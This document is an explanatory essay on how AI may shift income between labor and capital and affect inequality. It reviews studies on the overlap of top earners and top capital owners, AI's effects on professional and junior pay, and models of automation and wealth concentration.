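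Ranaldi and Milanovic also credit generous pensions, which they count as labor income in their main figures. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In 2017 a typical Danish pension replaced 84 percent of average earnings, but a Norwegian one replaced 45 percent, below the 53 percent average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

The Nordic combination is unusual, but countries with unequal pay don't necessarily have unequal capital income. *Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents across Time and Space* (2020) compares the very top of the two distributions in 52 countries and finds almost no relationship between how unequal a country's top salaries are and how unequal its top capital incomes are. It also finds that capital income is more unequal than labor income at the top.

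### Private pensions and the Nordic puzzle

The Nordic result depends on treating all pensions as deferred pay. In many countries, people also receive private or occupational pensions, paid from savings they built up while working. When Ranaldi and Milanovic count these as capital income, Denmark, Norway and Sweden rank among the other rich countries. Finland's IFC drops from 0.57, higher than Mexico's, to about 0.05, and the United Kingdom's drops from 0.27 to about 0.05. These two then have the most equal income mix of all 47 countries.

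Counting private pensions as capital income lowers the Nordic IFC in the 2021 calculations, because many people who are not rich draw these pensions, so capital income no longer goes mainly to the top. Ranaldi and Milanovic call the result "pensioner capitalism". In a later blog post, Milanovic (2025) instead argues that private pensions make the Nordic IFC high, since many old people live on capital and many younger people live on wages, but the 2021 calculations contradict this.

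How self-employment income is classified matters most in Latin America. In Brazil and Mexico, the poorest 90 percent of people receive more than two thirds of it. If a third of that income counts as capital income, as some economists assume, many street vendors and small farmers are recorded as earning capital income, and the IFC falls. Ranaldi and Milanovic avoid this by counting all self-employment income as labor income.

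### Does an equal income mix protect a country?

Ranaldi and Milanovic describe the income distribution of a country with an IFC of 0 as "insulated" from a rising capital share. Milanovic gives an example with three people who receive $150, $60 and $3, each getting a third of their income from capital. If AI doubles capital income, they receive $200, $80 and $4, and the richest still has 2.5 times as much as the middle person. If their starting incomes were the same but the richest person owned all the capital, the same doubling would produce $221, $60 and $3, and the richest would have 3.7 times as much as the middle person.

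Countries between these extremes are partly protected from the effect of a rising capital share. If the concentration coefficients stay the same, a one-point rise in the capital share raises the Gini by Cπ − Cw points. That difference is 0.34 in the Nordic countries and 0.21 in other rich countries, so a ten-point rise would increase their Ginis by about 3.4 and 2.1 points. By this calculation, the Nordic countries, the most equal in the data, are more exposed than most rich countries to a shift from labor to capital. If private pensions count as capital income, much of that extra exposure disappears.

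The insulation argument has two limits even in theory. First, it applies only to income ratios. In Milanovic's example, the dollar gap between the richest and middle person still grows from $90 to $120. Second, it assumes that everyone's capital income grows at the same rate. A family with a savings account and a family with shares in chip makers might both get a tenth of their income from capital, but a boom in chip shares would help only the second family.

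The bigger problem is that most people have no capital income to grow. Milanovic and Ranaldi (2026), in *Capitalization of the World*, use surveys from 51 countries with 4.6 billion people and count interest, dividends, rent and private pensions as capital income. Around 2020, 58 percent of these people lived in households with no capital income, and 73 percent had none or almost none, meaning less than $100 per person a year. The top 1 percent received 53 percent of all capital income. For 29 other large countries without suitable surveys, they used average income and inequality to predict the share of people with none or almost none. They estimate that this share is 79 percent across all 80 countries.

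Setting these figures beside the overlap shows that the two measure different things:

| Country | Overlap | People with little or no capital income, around 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 32 percent (2013) | 51 percent |
| United States | almost 30 percent | 55 percent |
| Italy | almost 30 percent | 83 percent |
| Japan | 16 percent | 83 percent |
| South Korea | 16 percent | 47 percent |
| Hungary | 9 percent | 98 percent |
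| Brazil | 8 percent | 96 percent |
| Mexico | 8 percent | 97 percent |

Italy and the United States have about the same overlap, though many more Americans than Italians have some capital income. South Koreans are even more likely than Americans to have some capital income, yet South Korea's overlap is about half that of the United States. Taiwan has the broadest ownership of any country in the study, but 37 percent of its people still have little or no capital income. No country is close to Milanovic's example, in which everyone has the same mix of capital and labor income.

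Capital ownership is also not spreading in most of the rich world. Between 2000 and 2020, the share of people with little or no capital income rose from 44 to 59 percent in Germany and from 65 to 74 percent in the United Kingdom, and it fell only from 58 to 55 percent in the United States. Across all the surveyed countries it fell from 88 to 73 percent, but China accounts for about 14 of those 15 points. The share in China fell from 97 to 51 percent, and its roughly 1.4 billion people make up nearly a third of the sample.

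These figures leave out the rent that homeowners save by living in their own houses, and they count a worker with a large retirement account as having no capital income until the account starts to pay out. Including the saved rent can change the results. Iacono and Ranaldi studied Italy from 1989 to 2016 and found that compositional inequality fell as capital income spread to the middle class. Most of that change came from rising home ownership, as Milanovic and Ranaldi note. Overall income inequality in Italy rose over the same period.

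A country can have a low IFC even if many of its people own no capital. Ranaldi and Milanovic calculate the index from the average incomes of each hundredth of the population, so it compares the mix of capital and labor income between richer and poorer groups, not between individuals. With private pensions counted as capital income, the United Kingdom's IFC is about 0.05, yet three quarters of its people have little or no capital income. The average mix is similar across the distribution because every income level includes both pensioners with capital income and workers without it. A small rise in the capital share would barely change the British Gini, but it would still favor a pensioner over a worker with the same income, and a large rise would open a wide gap between their incomes.

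*Global Distributions of Capital and Labor Incomes* (Ranaldi, 2021) treats everyone surveyed as living in one country and finds that the global IFC fell from 0.32 in 2000 to 0.04 in 2016. Ranaldi concludes that a higher global capital share would now have a limited effect on global inequality. But only 32 percent of those surveyed had any capital income in 2016, and without China the IFC rose from 0.19 to 0.26. He also notes that spreading capital income more widely exposes more people to financial crises.

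### What the surveys miss

All these comparisons rely on household surveys, which record only a small part of capital income. Capital makes up 4 or 5 percent of income in rich countries' surveys, far less than in national accounts. Higher incomes are usually rarer, in a regular pattern called a Pareto distribution, but Milanovic and Ranaldi find that capital incomes above about $40,000 per person are much rarer in the surveys than this pattern predicts. When they correct for the missing income, the top 1 percent's share of the world's capital income rises from just over half to about three quarters.

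Surveys miss the largest share of capital income in poorer countries. Mexico's capital income in 2020 was about $3,500 per person in the national accounts, while the survey average for interest, dividends and rent was $29. For the United States, the figures are about $18,000 and $3,000. Surveys could never match the national totals, which include profits that companies keep and part of self-employment income, but American surveys capture about a sixth of the total and Mexican surveys less than a hundredth.

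The low overlap in Mexico is hard to interpret. If 97 percent of Mexicans report less than $100 of capital income, so do about 70 percent of the top tenth by capital income. Many of them may have reported none, in which case their place in the top tenth depends on how the researchers break ties. Breaking ties at random would pull the overlap toward 10 percent, close to the 8 percent that Milanovic reports. Mexico's richest owners may well live without salaries, as he argues, but the low overlap is weak evidence for it. The same caution applies to Brazil and Hungary.

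Better records can change the results in rich countries too. Aaberge, Modalsli and colleagues (2024), in *How Business Income Measures Affect Income Inequality and the Tax Burden*, used Norwegian registers from 2001 to 2018 to assign company profits to owners in the year the company earned them, rather than when it paid dividends. By this measure, the top 1 percent's share of income was more than twice the share in official statistics. An owner who leaves profits in the company can look poor in a survey, so the Norwegian method might add many business owners to the capital-rich. The overlap could rise or fall, depending on how many of them also draw high salaries.

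The country figures for the overlap are also old. They come from surveys in 2018 or earlier, before generative AI could have affected salaries or share prices.

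## Whether AI raises or lowers the pay of top earners

Since those surveys, AI has reached many of the occupations that labor-rich people work in. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) combines federal employment data with records of AI use and finds that Americans in high-paying jobs that require extensive education are more likely than others to encounter AI at work. Economists call an occupation "exposed" if AI can do or speed up many of its tasks. Exposure alone does not determine whether pay rises or falls. A lawyer's pay, for example, also depends on which tasks AI takes over, how many other people can do the rest, how much more legal work clients buy as it gets cheaper, and which work the law reserves for lawyers.

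### Expert and inexpert tasks

Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median controller in the United States earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor (2024) attributes the difference to expertise, the knowledge or competence that a task requires. Most controllers could work as crossing guards immediately, but a guard would need years of training to replace a controller. Expertise earns a premium only if the work requires it and few people have it.

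Autor and Thompson apply this idea to automation. Most jobs mix expert tasks with inexpert ones. If software takes over the inexpert tasks, the remaining work is harder, fewer people qualify for it, and pay rises. If software takes over the expert tasks, more people qualify and pay falls. American accounting clerks lost their filing and arithmetic to computers but kept the difficult reconciliations. Over about four decades, their wages rose 39 percent and their employment fell 32 percent. Inventory clerks lost the pricing and tracking calculations and kept the counting and stocking. Their wages fell 13 percent while their employment grew 175 percent.

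Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They rate a task as expert if its description uses rare, specialized words. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from a period when programmers had to spell out every step. That software could not do much of the work of doctors, lawyers and managers, because nobody could write down the rules for it. AI learns from examples, so it can take over expert tasks that older software could not do.

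The same task can also be one of the more skilled parts of one job and one of the less skilled parts of another. Basic coding is routine work for a senior engineer but most of what a junior engineer is paid for, so the same coding tool can raise the senior engineer's salary and lower the junior engineer's.

Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* uses Michael Kremer's O-ring model to give another reason professionals may gain. In that model a product depends on several essential activities, and doing one badly reduces the value of the whole. If AI handles a surgeon's paperwork, the surgeon has more time for operations, and the value of the whole service depends more on how well those operations go. The gain lasts only while some essential task still needs a person.

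Licensing and liability determine who may compete for the work. AI might let a nurse diagnose as well as a doctor, but if only doctors may sign the diagnosis, the nurse can't undercut the doctor's fee. Professional bodies therefore have a reason to resist some kinds of automation. But such protection may not help everyone in the profession. In the model in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans 2026), rules that keep a set of tasks together in one job can save the top job but eliminate the less expert job that used to include the automated task.

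### One tool, three outcomes for a lawyer

Lecture slides from MIT (2026) describe an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks to automation. Productivity rises whichever tasks are automated, but wages rise if those tasks require little expertise and stay flat or fall if they require a lot.

Suppose that 100 lawyers in a city each write 100 contracts a year at $4,000 apiece, so each earns $400,000. A contract takes 20 hours, and a new AI tool does 5 of them. If the lawyers keep working 2,000 hours a year, each can now write 133 contracts. Clients will buy the extra contracts only at a lower price. How much lower depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases grow when the price falls by 1 percent. If output per lawyer grows by a factor g and the number of lawyers by a factor n, then

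new pay / old pay = g^(1 − 1/ε) × n^(−1/ε).

Here g is 20/15, or about 1.33. The example ignores the cost of the software and the office.

| Tasks the tool takes over | Lawyers competing | Elasticity of demand | Price per contract | Pay per lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching and formatting | 100 | 2 | $3,464 | $462,000 |
| Analysis that took years to learn | 200 | 2 | $2,449 | $327,000 |
| Searching and formatting | 100 | 0.5 | $2,250 | $300,000 |

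When an AI tool does lawyers' searching and formatting and demand is elastic, their pay rises by 15 percent. When it does the analysis, people who could not write a reliable contract before can now do so. If these newcomers increased the number of lawyers by a third, the gain would disappear, and if they doubled it, pay would fall to 18 percent below its original level. If a licensing rule kept them out, each of the original 100 lawyers would earn $462,000, even though the tool had taken over their most expert work.

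Licensing does not protect lawyers' pay when demand is inelastic, because existing lawyers still compete with each other and drive the price down. Demand for wills is probably inelastic, since few people would buy a second will if the price fell. Demand for contract review may be more elastic, because many small firms now sign agreements that no lawyer has read.

### Who expects senior pay to rise, and who expects it to fall

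Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, suggest that AI substitutes for codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, but may complement tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice and mentoring. Senior professionals have more tacit knowledge than recent graduates, so on this view AI would make them more valuable.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models experts who give some tasks to machines and hire novices for the rest. The most skilled experts gain the most from automation, because the machines do the work better than novices and that improvement is worth more to a better expert. Sufficiently skilled experts would automate every task they could, even if novices worked for free.

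Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers by their role in production. Routine coders and legal clerks compete directly with AI, so their wages fall as AI gets cheaper. Doctors and managers work with AI, and their wages grow in line with the economy. The wages of machine learning engineers and others essential for building AI grow faster than the economy, since AI companies and all other firms compete to hire them. The result for doctors and managers follows from the assumption that AI can't replace them, which is disputed by those who expect AI to lower top earners' pay.

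Autor argues that AI could weaken the position of elite professionals, and he welcomes this. Computers gathered and organized information, which left professionals more time for decisions, and the earnings of people with law, medical and engineering degrees rose steeply. AI can help with the decisions themselves. A nurse with the right training and AI advice might do work that now goes to a doctor, which would reduce the "monopoly power" of doctors over medical care and of lawyers over documents. Autor says this is attainable but does not forecast it. *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*, by Gardels, describes a later conversation in which Autor still expected mid-level professions such as nursing, design and production management to gain.

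Automation also becomes more attractive to firms as the wage for a task rises, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu explains in *Study* (Dizikes, 2026). The research he was describing found that firms in the United States since 1980 have often used automation to replace workers who earned a wage premium. If AI can do an hour of a lawyer's work and an hour of a clerk's work equally well, replacing the lawyer's hour saves far more money.

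AI could raise top earners' pay at first and lower it later. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the productivity effect of automation initially outweighs the displacement effect, so wages rise. Later they fall, and they collapse as the economy approaches full automation. In one simulation, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns ever higher wages while most other workers lose out. This could split the labor-rich, with the pay of a few star surgeons and fund managers rising further above that of ordinary specialists.

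The argument that AI complements top earners' work, and so raises their pay, was easier to make when AI could only draft and summarize. Now that models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, it is hard to argue that expert reasoning itself is beyond AI's ability. The better arguments for high pay for senior staff rest on things that reasoning alone does not provide, such as clients' trust, access to a firm's private information, and someone a court can hold responsible.

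### Junior workers

The best-known evidence concerns people far below the top tenth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent.

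Firms hired fewer young people in exposed jobs but did not lay off more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used usage records from Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work alongside the model. For the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on handing over tasks. For workers aged 41 to 49, it was about 2 points higher in occupations one standard deviation higher on working alongside the model. This age pattern fits the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge, since beginners rely more on what they learned from textbooks.

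It is less clear how much of this decline is due to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the relative decline in the most exposed fifth shrinks from 18 to 9 points. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs for young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, which is more representative of the US workforce.

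Danish evidence gives less support for an effect on pay, and it comes from a study better suited to identifying causes. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 exposed occupations, including legal professionals, financial advisers and software developers. The study compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived. The average effect on earnings was about zero, the data rule out effects larger than 2 percent, and none of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but workplaces that had adopted chatbots did not drive the decline.

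This comparison could miss an effect that spreads through a whole occupation. If some law firms use AI to cut their prices, other firms may have to cut theirs too, and pay would fall for both users and non-users. The records also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own.

Many people who have tried AI at work do not use it heavily. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys from 2024 and 2025 in which close to half of US workers used AI. In the Danish survey, about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them, but only 7 percent used them daily. Where the employer encouraged chatbots, supplied its own tools and offered training, 93 percent had used them and 28 percent used them daily. Even the daily users saw no measurable change in earnings. But they were a minority in both groups, and the chatbots of 2024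 could do much less than current models, so AI could still have larger effects on pay later.

Experiments show that AI can narrow differences in performance between workers. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant. Their productivity rose by 15 percent on average, and by about 30 percent among the least experienced and least skilled. In another experiment, nearly 1,200 adults worked on a business problem, and access to AI closed about three quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated people.

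If pay followed performance, the premium for education and experience would shrink. But neither experiment measured pay, and customer-support agents rarely earn enough to reach the top tenth. The support tool also learned from the best agents' past conversations, which suits recurring problems. It is less clear that such a tool would help a junior lawyer match a senior one in a new kind of dispute. The payroll figures also suggest that firms may respond to more productive novices by hiring fewer of them.

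### Pay in and near the top tenth

Several studies suggest that pay for experienced workers is steady or rising. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reports that average weekly wages rose 7.5 percent nationally from fall 2022 to early 2026, 8.5 percent in the tenth of industries most exposed to AI, and 16.7 percent in computer systems design. According to Fortune (2026), pay grew most in exposed fields where experienced workers earn far more than beginners, and fell in jobs such as ticket agent and fast-food cook, where AI can replace both groups.

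Averages like these can rise without anybody getting a raise. If a software team has four juniors on $80,000 and six seniors on $180,000, the average salary is $140,000. With two fewer juniors, the average would be $155,000. This probably explains some of the growth in average pay in computer systems design, since employment there has lagged behind the rest of the economy.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly avoid the problem by following people who stay in the same firm. These workers' inflation-adjusted base pay grew slightly more slowly in jobs exposed to AI. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which make up much of the income of senior bankers and engineers, so the data would leave out many of the most important changes in top earners' pay.

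*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), by the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025. In this study, real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in occupations with high AI use, with no detectable effect on employment. According to The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls*, the gap was 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and zero in the highest-paid quarter. This is the most direct comparison between top earners and others, and it does not suggest that AI has reduced top pay.

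The clearest evidence that AI lowers the pay of top earners comes from Beijing. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) tracks neighborhoods from 2018 to 2024. In those most exposed to generative AI, the share of high-skill jobs rose sharply after 2021, while pay for those jobs fell substantially. But wages there peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, so something else must have started the decline.

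The newest American figures show the pay of top earners slipping. In the third quarter of 2026, a full-time employee needed $2,919 a week, or about $152,000 a year, to be in the top tenth, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 edition gives the level a year earlier, which makes it possible to compare groups:

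| Full-time US employees | Weekly pay, third quarter 2025 | Weekly pay, third quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of the top tenth | $2,903 | $2,919 | +0.6 percent |
| Median | $1,214 | $1,232 | +1.5 percent |
| Threshold of the bottom tenth | $616 | $634 | +2.9 percent |
| Median, professional occupations | $1,580 | $1,594 | +0.9 percent |
| Median, management, business and finance | $1,783 | $1,823 | +2.2 percent |
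| Median, construction and extraction | $1,115 | $1,172 | +5.1 percent |

Consumer prices rose by 3.5 percent, so the top threshold fell by almost 3 percent in real terms. Construction workers gained on professionals, as one would expect if AI were substituting for professional work. But this is one year of survey data, and median professional pay had risen by 5 percent the year before. The threshold for the top tenth fell by 4 percent among people with advanced degrees and rose by more than 6 percent among people with only a bachelor's degree, a difference that looks more like sampling error than an effect of AI. Pay was also weak generally. Indeed Hiring Lab found that real private-sector wages were 0.4 percent lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the first fall since 2022.

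These figures also leave out the self-employed, including many law partners and doctors with their own practices. Evidence on medicine is particularly thin, since the Danish survey did not include doctors either. Lawyers and financial managers have relatively low exposure to AI by the measure Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, below that of bank tellers, bookkeepers and receptionists. But the measure is based on what older models could do, and it may understate how much of a lawyer's work AI can do now.

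Because the overlap depends on ranks, a pay cut changes it only by moving people out of the top tenth. The lawyer in the example would still be labor-rich in the worst case, earning $300,000. A software engineer earning $165,000 would drop out of the top tenth after a cut of about 8 percent if the threshold stayed the same.

The decline in junior hiring could take a decade or more to affect the top tenth of earners. Firms would normally choose their senior staff of the late 2030s from today's junior lawyers and engineers. If firms train too few juniors and still need human judgment, senior staff will be scarce and expensive. But if AI can do the work of senior staff by then, firms will not need to replace those who leave.

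## How AI changes income from capital and who receives it

When a firm uses software to do a senior lawyer's or engineer's work, the salary it saves goes to other people. The makers of the software, the owners of the chips and data centers, and the firm's shareholders can each take part of it, and customers get the rest through lower prices. The owners' share depends on how scarce capital is and how hard the companies selling AI compete with each other.

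### Why automation can make fortunes grow faster

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) argue in *Uneven Growth* that automation increases the capital share and also raises the return on wealth (the yearly income from each dollar of assets), which makes existing fortunes grow faster and ownership more concentrated.

When machines can do more tasks, firms want more of them and compete for the money to pay for them, which raises the return on capital. In textbook growth models, savers respond to any increase in this return by saving more, until it falls back to its original level. The productivity gain then goes to wages, which is why wages rise when Bastani and colleagues assume that firms can rent unlimited capital at a constant price.

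Moll and colleagues assume that savings respond less than this, because families lose fortunes as well as build them. An heir may spend an inheritance, or a business may fail. In their model, every household has the same small chance each year, p, of losing all its wealth and starting again with only its pay. Other households have to keep saving to replace what these households lose, and they do so only if the return is high enough to make waiting worthwhile. In the simplest version,

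r = ρ + p × σ × π,

where r is the return on wealth, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, σ is their reluctance to postpone spending, and π is the capital share of income after depreciation. Automation raises π, so r rises too and stays higher.

The wealth of a household that avoids a loss, including the value of its future wages, grows at a rate of (r − ρ)/σ a year. If σ is 2, a return that is 0.7 percentage points higher adds 0.35 points to that rate, which makes the household's wealth about 15 percent larger after 40 years than it would have been. A household with no savings gains nothing from the higher return.

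Moll and colleagues work through an example in which capital's share of income, before depreciation, rises from 34.5 to 43 percent, as it did in the United States between 1980 and 2014. The return on wealth goes up from 6.5 to 7.2 percent and output grows by 11 percent, but the average wage ends up 1 percent lower. It may seem odd that such a small change in the return can cancel the gain to workers. The reason is an accounting identity:

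productivity gain = labor share × wage growth + capital share × growth in the cost of renting capital.

In the example, automation raises productivity by 2.5 percent. If the cost of renting capital, including depreciation, rises by 10 percent (roughly one percentage point), capital owners receive extra income worth about 3.5 percent of output, because capital's share is 34.5 percent. That is more than the whole productivity gain, so wages have to fall by a little over 1 percent.

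Moll and colleagues estimate that investors' overall return has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980. Interest rates fell for most of this period, but they argue that the return on business capital and shares rose while the return on government bonds fell. Their full simulation, which adds risky investments, reproduces about three quarters of the increase in inequality at the very top of the American income distribution. Automation probably explains less than that, because they assume that it caused the whole decline in labor's share of income.

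Automation's effects on consumption and capital also depend on who receives the profits. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models an economy where some of those profits go to owners outside the country's households. If ownership is concentrated, low-skilled workers lose many tasks, and old equipment quickly becomes obsolete, then households consume less than they would without automation and the capital stock shrinks. With broader ownership, larger productivity gains, and slower obsolescence, consumption and the capital stock both grow. The paper's rough comparison with American data places the United States near the boundary between the two cases, but Bayraktar chose several key values to define the scenarios rather than estimating them.

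### A simulation of AI in Britain

*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, adapts the model of Moll and colleagues to study AI in the United Kingdom. It uses a survey of household wealth from 2016 to 2020 that covers 28,588 employees in 14,780 households. It ranks occupations by how closely AI's abilities match those the job requires, and defines as exposed the top group, which accounts for 30 percent of all hours worked.

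About 60 percent of workers at the 90th income percentile have jobs exposed to AI, compared with 15 percent at the 10th. Earlier automation mostly replaced routine work, and nearly half of the lowest-paid workers were in jobs exposed to it, compared with fewer than a fifth of the highest-paid. The highest-paid also own the most wealth, and they keep more of it in shares and in pension accounts that rise and fall with the market.

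The simulation includes a higher return on capital as well as the displacement and productivity effects on pay. Nobody knows how large the change will be, so Rockall and colleagues assume that AI will add 5.5 percentage points to the capital share between 2014 and 2048, as much as automation did between 1980 and 2014. Changes in the Gini coefficients below are in points on a scale of 100.

| Change | Earlier automation | AI replaces workers | AI also complements some workers | Firms choose how much AI to adopt |
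|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini of wages | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 | −3.91 |
| Gini of wealth | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 | +13.67 |
| Capital share | +5.5 points | +5.5 points | +5.5 points | +10.2 points |
| Output | +9.6 percent | +10.6 percent | +10.6 percent | +20.7 percent |
| Average wage | +0.2 percent | +0.2 percent | +0.2 percent | −0.5 percent |

Earlier automation made both wages and wealth more unequal. AI makes wages more equal, because highly paid workers lose tasks while low-paid workers benefit from higher productivity. But highly paid workers also own much of the capital, and at the top of the distribution, the extra capital income more than makes up for the lost wages.

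High-paid jobs also tend to be the ones that AI complements, for example because they involve responsibility for other people. When Rockall and colleagues allow for this, the reduction in wage inequality almost disappears, but the increase in wealth inequality barely changes. The wealth result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, though, because only a tenth of households can invest in business capital, and a higher return on that capital is bound to widen the gap between them and everyone else.

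In the first three simulations, firms automate every task that a machine can do, but in the last they compare the cost of capital with the cost of a worker. Capital costs more for complex tasks, while a worker costs the same whatever the complexity. Firms therefore automate tasks up to the level of complexity at which the two costs are equal, and that level is higher where pay is higher. With the values Rockall and colleagues use, doubling the wage raises the cutoff by about a quarter even before AI arrives, and by more once firms can pay for AI. Firms thus have the strongest incentive to adopt AI where it replaces highly paid workers. In this simulation, the capital share and the Gini of wealth each rise by almost twice as much as in the baseline.

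Rockall and colleagues then add a 15 percent tax on capital and distribute the revenue equally to all households as a basic income. Compared with AI without the tax, the wealth Gini falls by 3.74 points. The wage Gini rises by 0.70 points before the payments, because the tax discourages firms from automating highly paid work, but falls by 3.44 points after them. Output falls by 26.9 percent and average wages by 11.8 percent. The poorest households are better off, but the average worker is worse off even after receiving the basic income.

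The loss of output from the tax is surprisingly large. If AI raises output from 100 to 120.7 and the tax then lowers it by 26.9 percent, output ends at about 88, which is lower than with neither AI nor the tax. The loss can be this large because the tax applies to every machine and building, old or new, and firms in the model respond strongly to a higher cost of capital. The simulation illustrates the trade-off well, but the size of the effect would need support from evidence on how firms respond to real taxes. Rockall and colleagues also leave out self-employed people, new kinds of work and the possibility that workers change occupations.

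### If machines could do all the work

In these models people still do some of the tasks. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), instead consider an economy in which AI and robots can do everything. Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this argument was wrong about the past but will probably hold in the future.

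The difference lies in how easily capital replaces labor. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, s. If the amount of capital per worker grows by a factor g, then

new capital income / new labor income = (old capital income / old labor income) × g^(1 − 1/s).

Suppose capital gets 40 percent of income and the amount of capital doubles. If s, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is 0.5, capital's share falls to 25 percent, because there are too few workers to use the extra machines well and the return on capital drops sharply. If s is 2, the share rises to about 49 percent. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. On that evidence, saving by the rich has limited its own gains, because it lowered their returns and raised everyone's wages. Once robots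 can do any job, extra capital can be used without workers, so this limit disappears.

Under full automation, the distribution of income would follow the distribution of wealth. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 42 for income and 75 for wealth, so if everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 75. But the poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Company shares, which have a Gini coefficient above 90, would gain much more. Trammell and Patel think the income Gini could reach about 95, compared with a recorded maximum of 63, in South Africa in 2014. It could keep rising, because people who save more or have access to better investments would accumulate wealth faster. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a worldwide, progressive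 tax on capital could prevent this.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that the capital share may rise a good deal but doubts that it will reach 100 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (s) is 2, capital per worker would have to grow sixteenfold for capital to receive 73 percent of income, and 256-fold for it to receive 91 percent. Capital keeps growing only while the return on new investment covers savers' impatience and depreciation. Albrecht suggests 3 percent a year for impatience and perhaps 30 percent for depreciation, since next year's AI hardware makes this year's obsolete. The return would therefore have to stay above 33 percent however much capital there was. Power stations and factory buildings lose value far more slowly than AI chips, so this figure probably overstates the obstacle for an automated economy as a whole.

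Clients' trust and legal responsibility may protect the pay of senior professionals. According to Inference Magazine's *Will there be extreme inequality from AI?*, the same factors could also preserve labor's share of total income. But customers' tastes and the law can change.

Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's proposed tax on capital. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they respond to a tax by investing less until the return before tax rises enough to compensate them. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages, so they bear the cost. Albrecht argues that Trammell and Patel's explanation of inequality relies on capital multiplying and moving easily, while their tax requires it to stay put.

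Both this objection and the mechanism in *Uneven Growth* depend on how strongly savings respond to the return. If they respond without limit, a tax on capital falls on workers, but automation can't raise the return on wealth for long. If they respond weakly, automation enriches owners, and a tax recovers some of their gains. Albrecht's point is strongest while wages still make up much of people's income. In the fully automated economy that Trammell and Patel describe, a tax would have hardly any wages left to lower. They concede that their tax would slow growth but would still recommend it.

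### What the labor share measures

Official figures show that workers' share of income has fallen but is still far from zero. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income (the total income from producing the country's output) in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year below 50 percent since records began in 1929. The labor share of 52.8 percent in the second quarter is a different measure, which covers only nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate of self-employed people's labor income.

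The other 50.4 percent includes profit, but also taxes on production, the earnings of the self-employed, rent, and depreciation, which is the money needed to replace worn-out equipment. National accountants count as rent what homeowners would pay if they did not own their homes. In a well-known criticism of Piketty, which Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read* (2014) discusses, the economist Matthew Rognlie argued that housing explains nearly all of the recent rise in capital income and that depreciation accounts for much of the rest of the apparent gain to capital.

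If Rognlie is right about housing, the past rise in the capital share is a poor guide to what AI will do, because higher rents don't come from machines replacing workers. The point about depreciation is weaker for AI. Equitable Growth cites work by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman showing that when new technology makes capital cheaper, labor's share falls both before and after subtracting depreciation.

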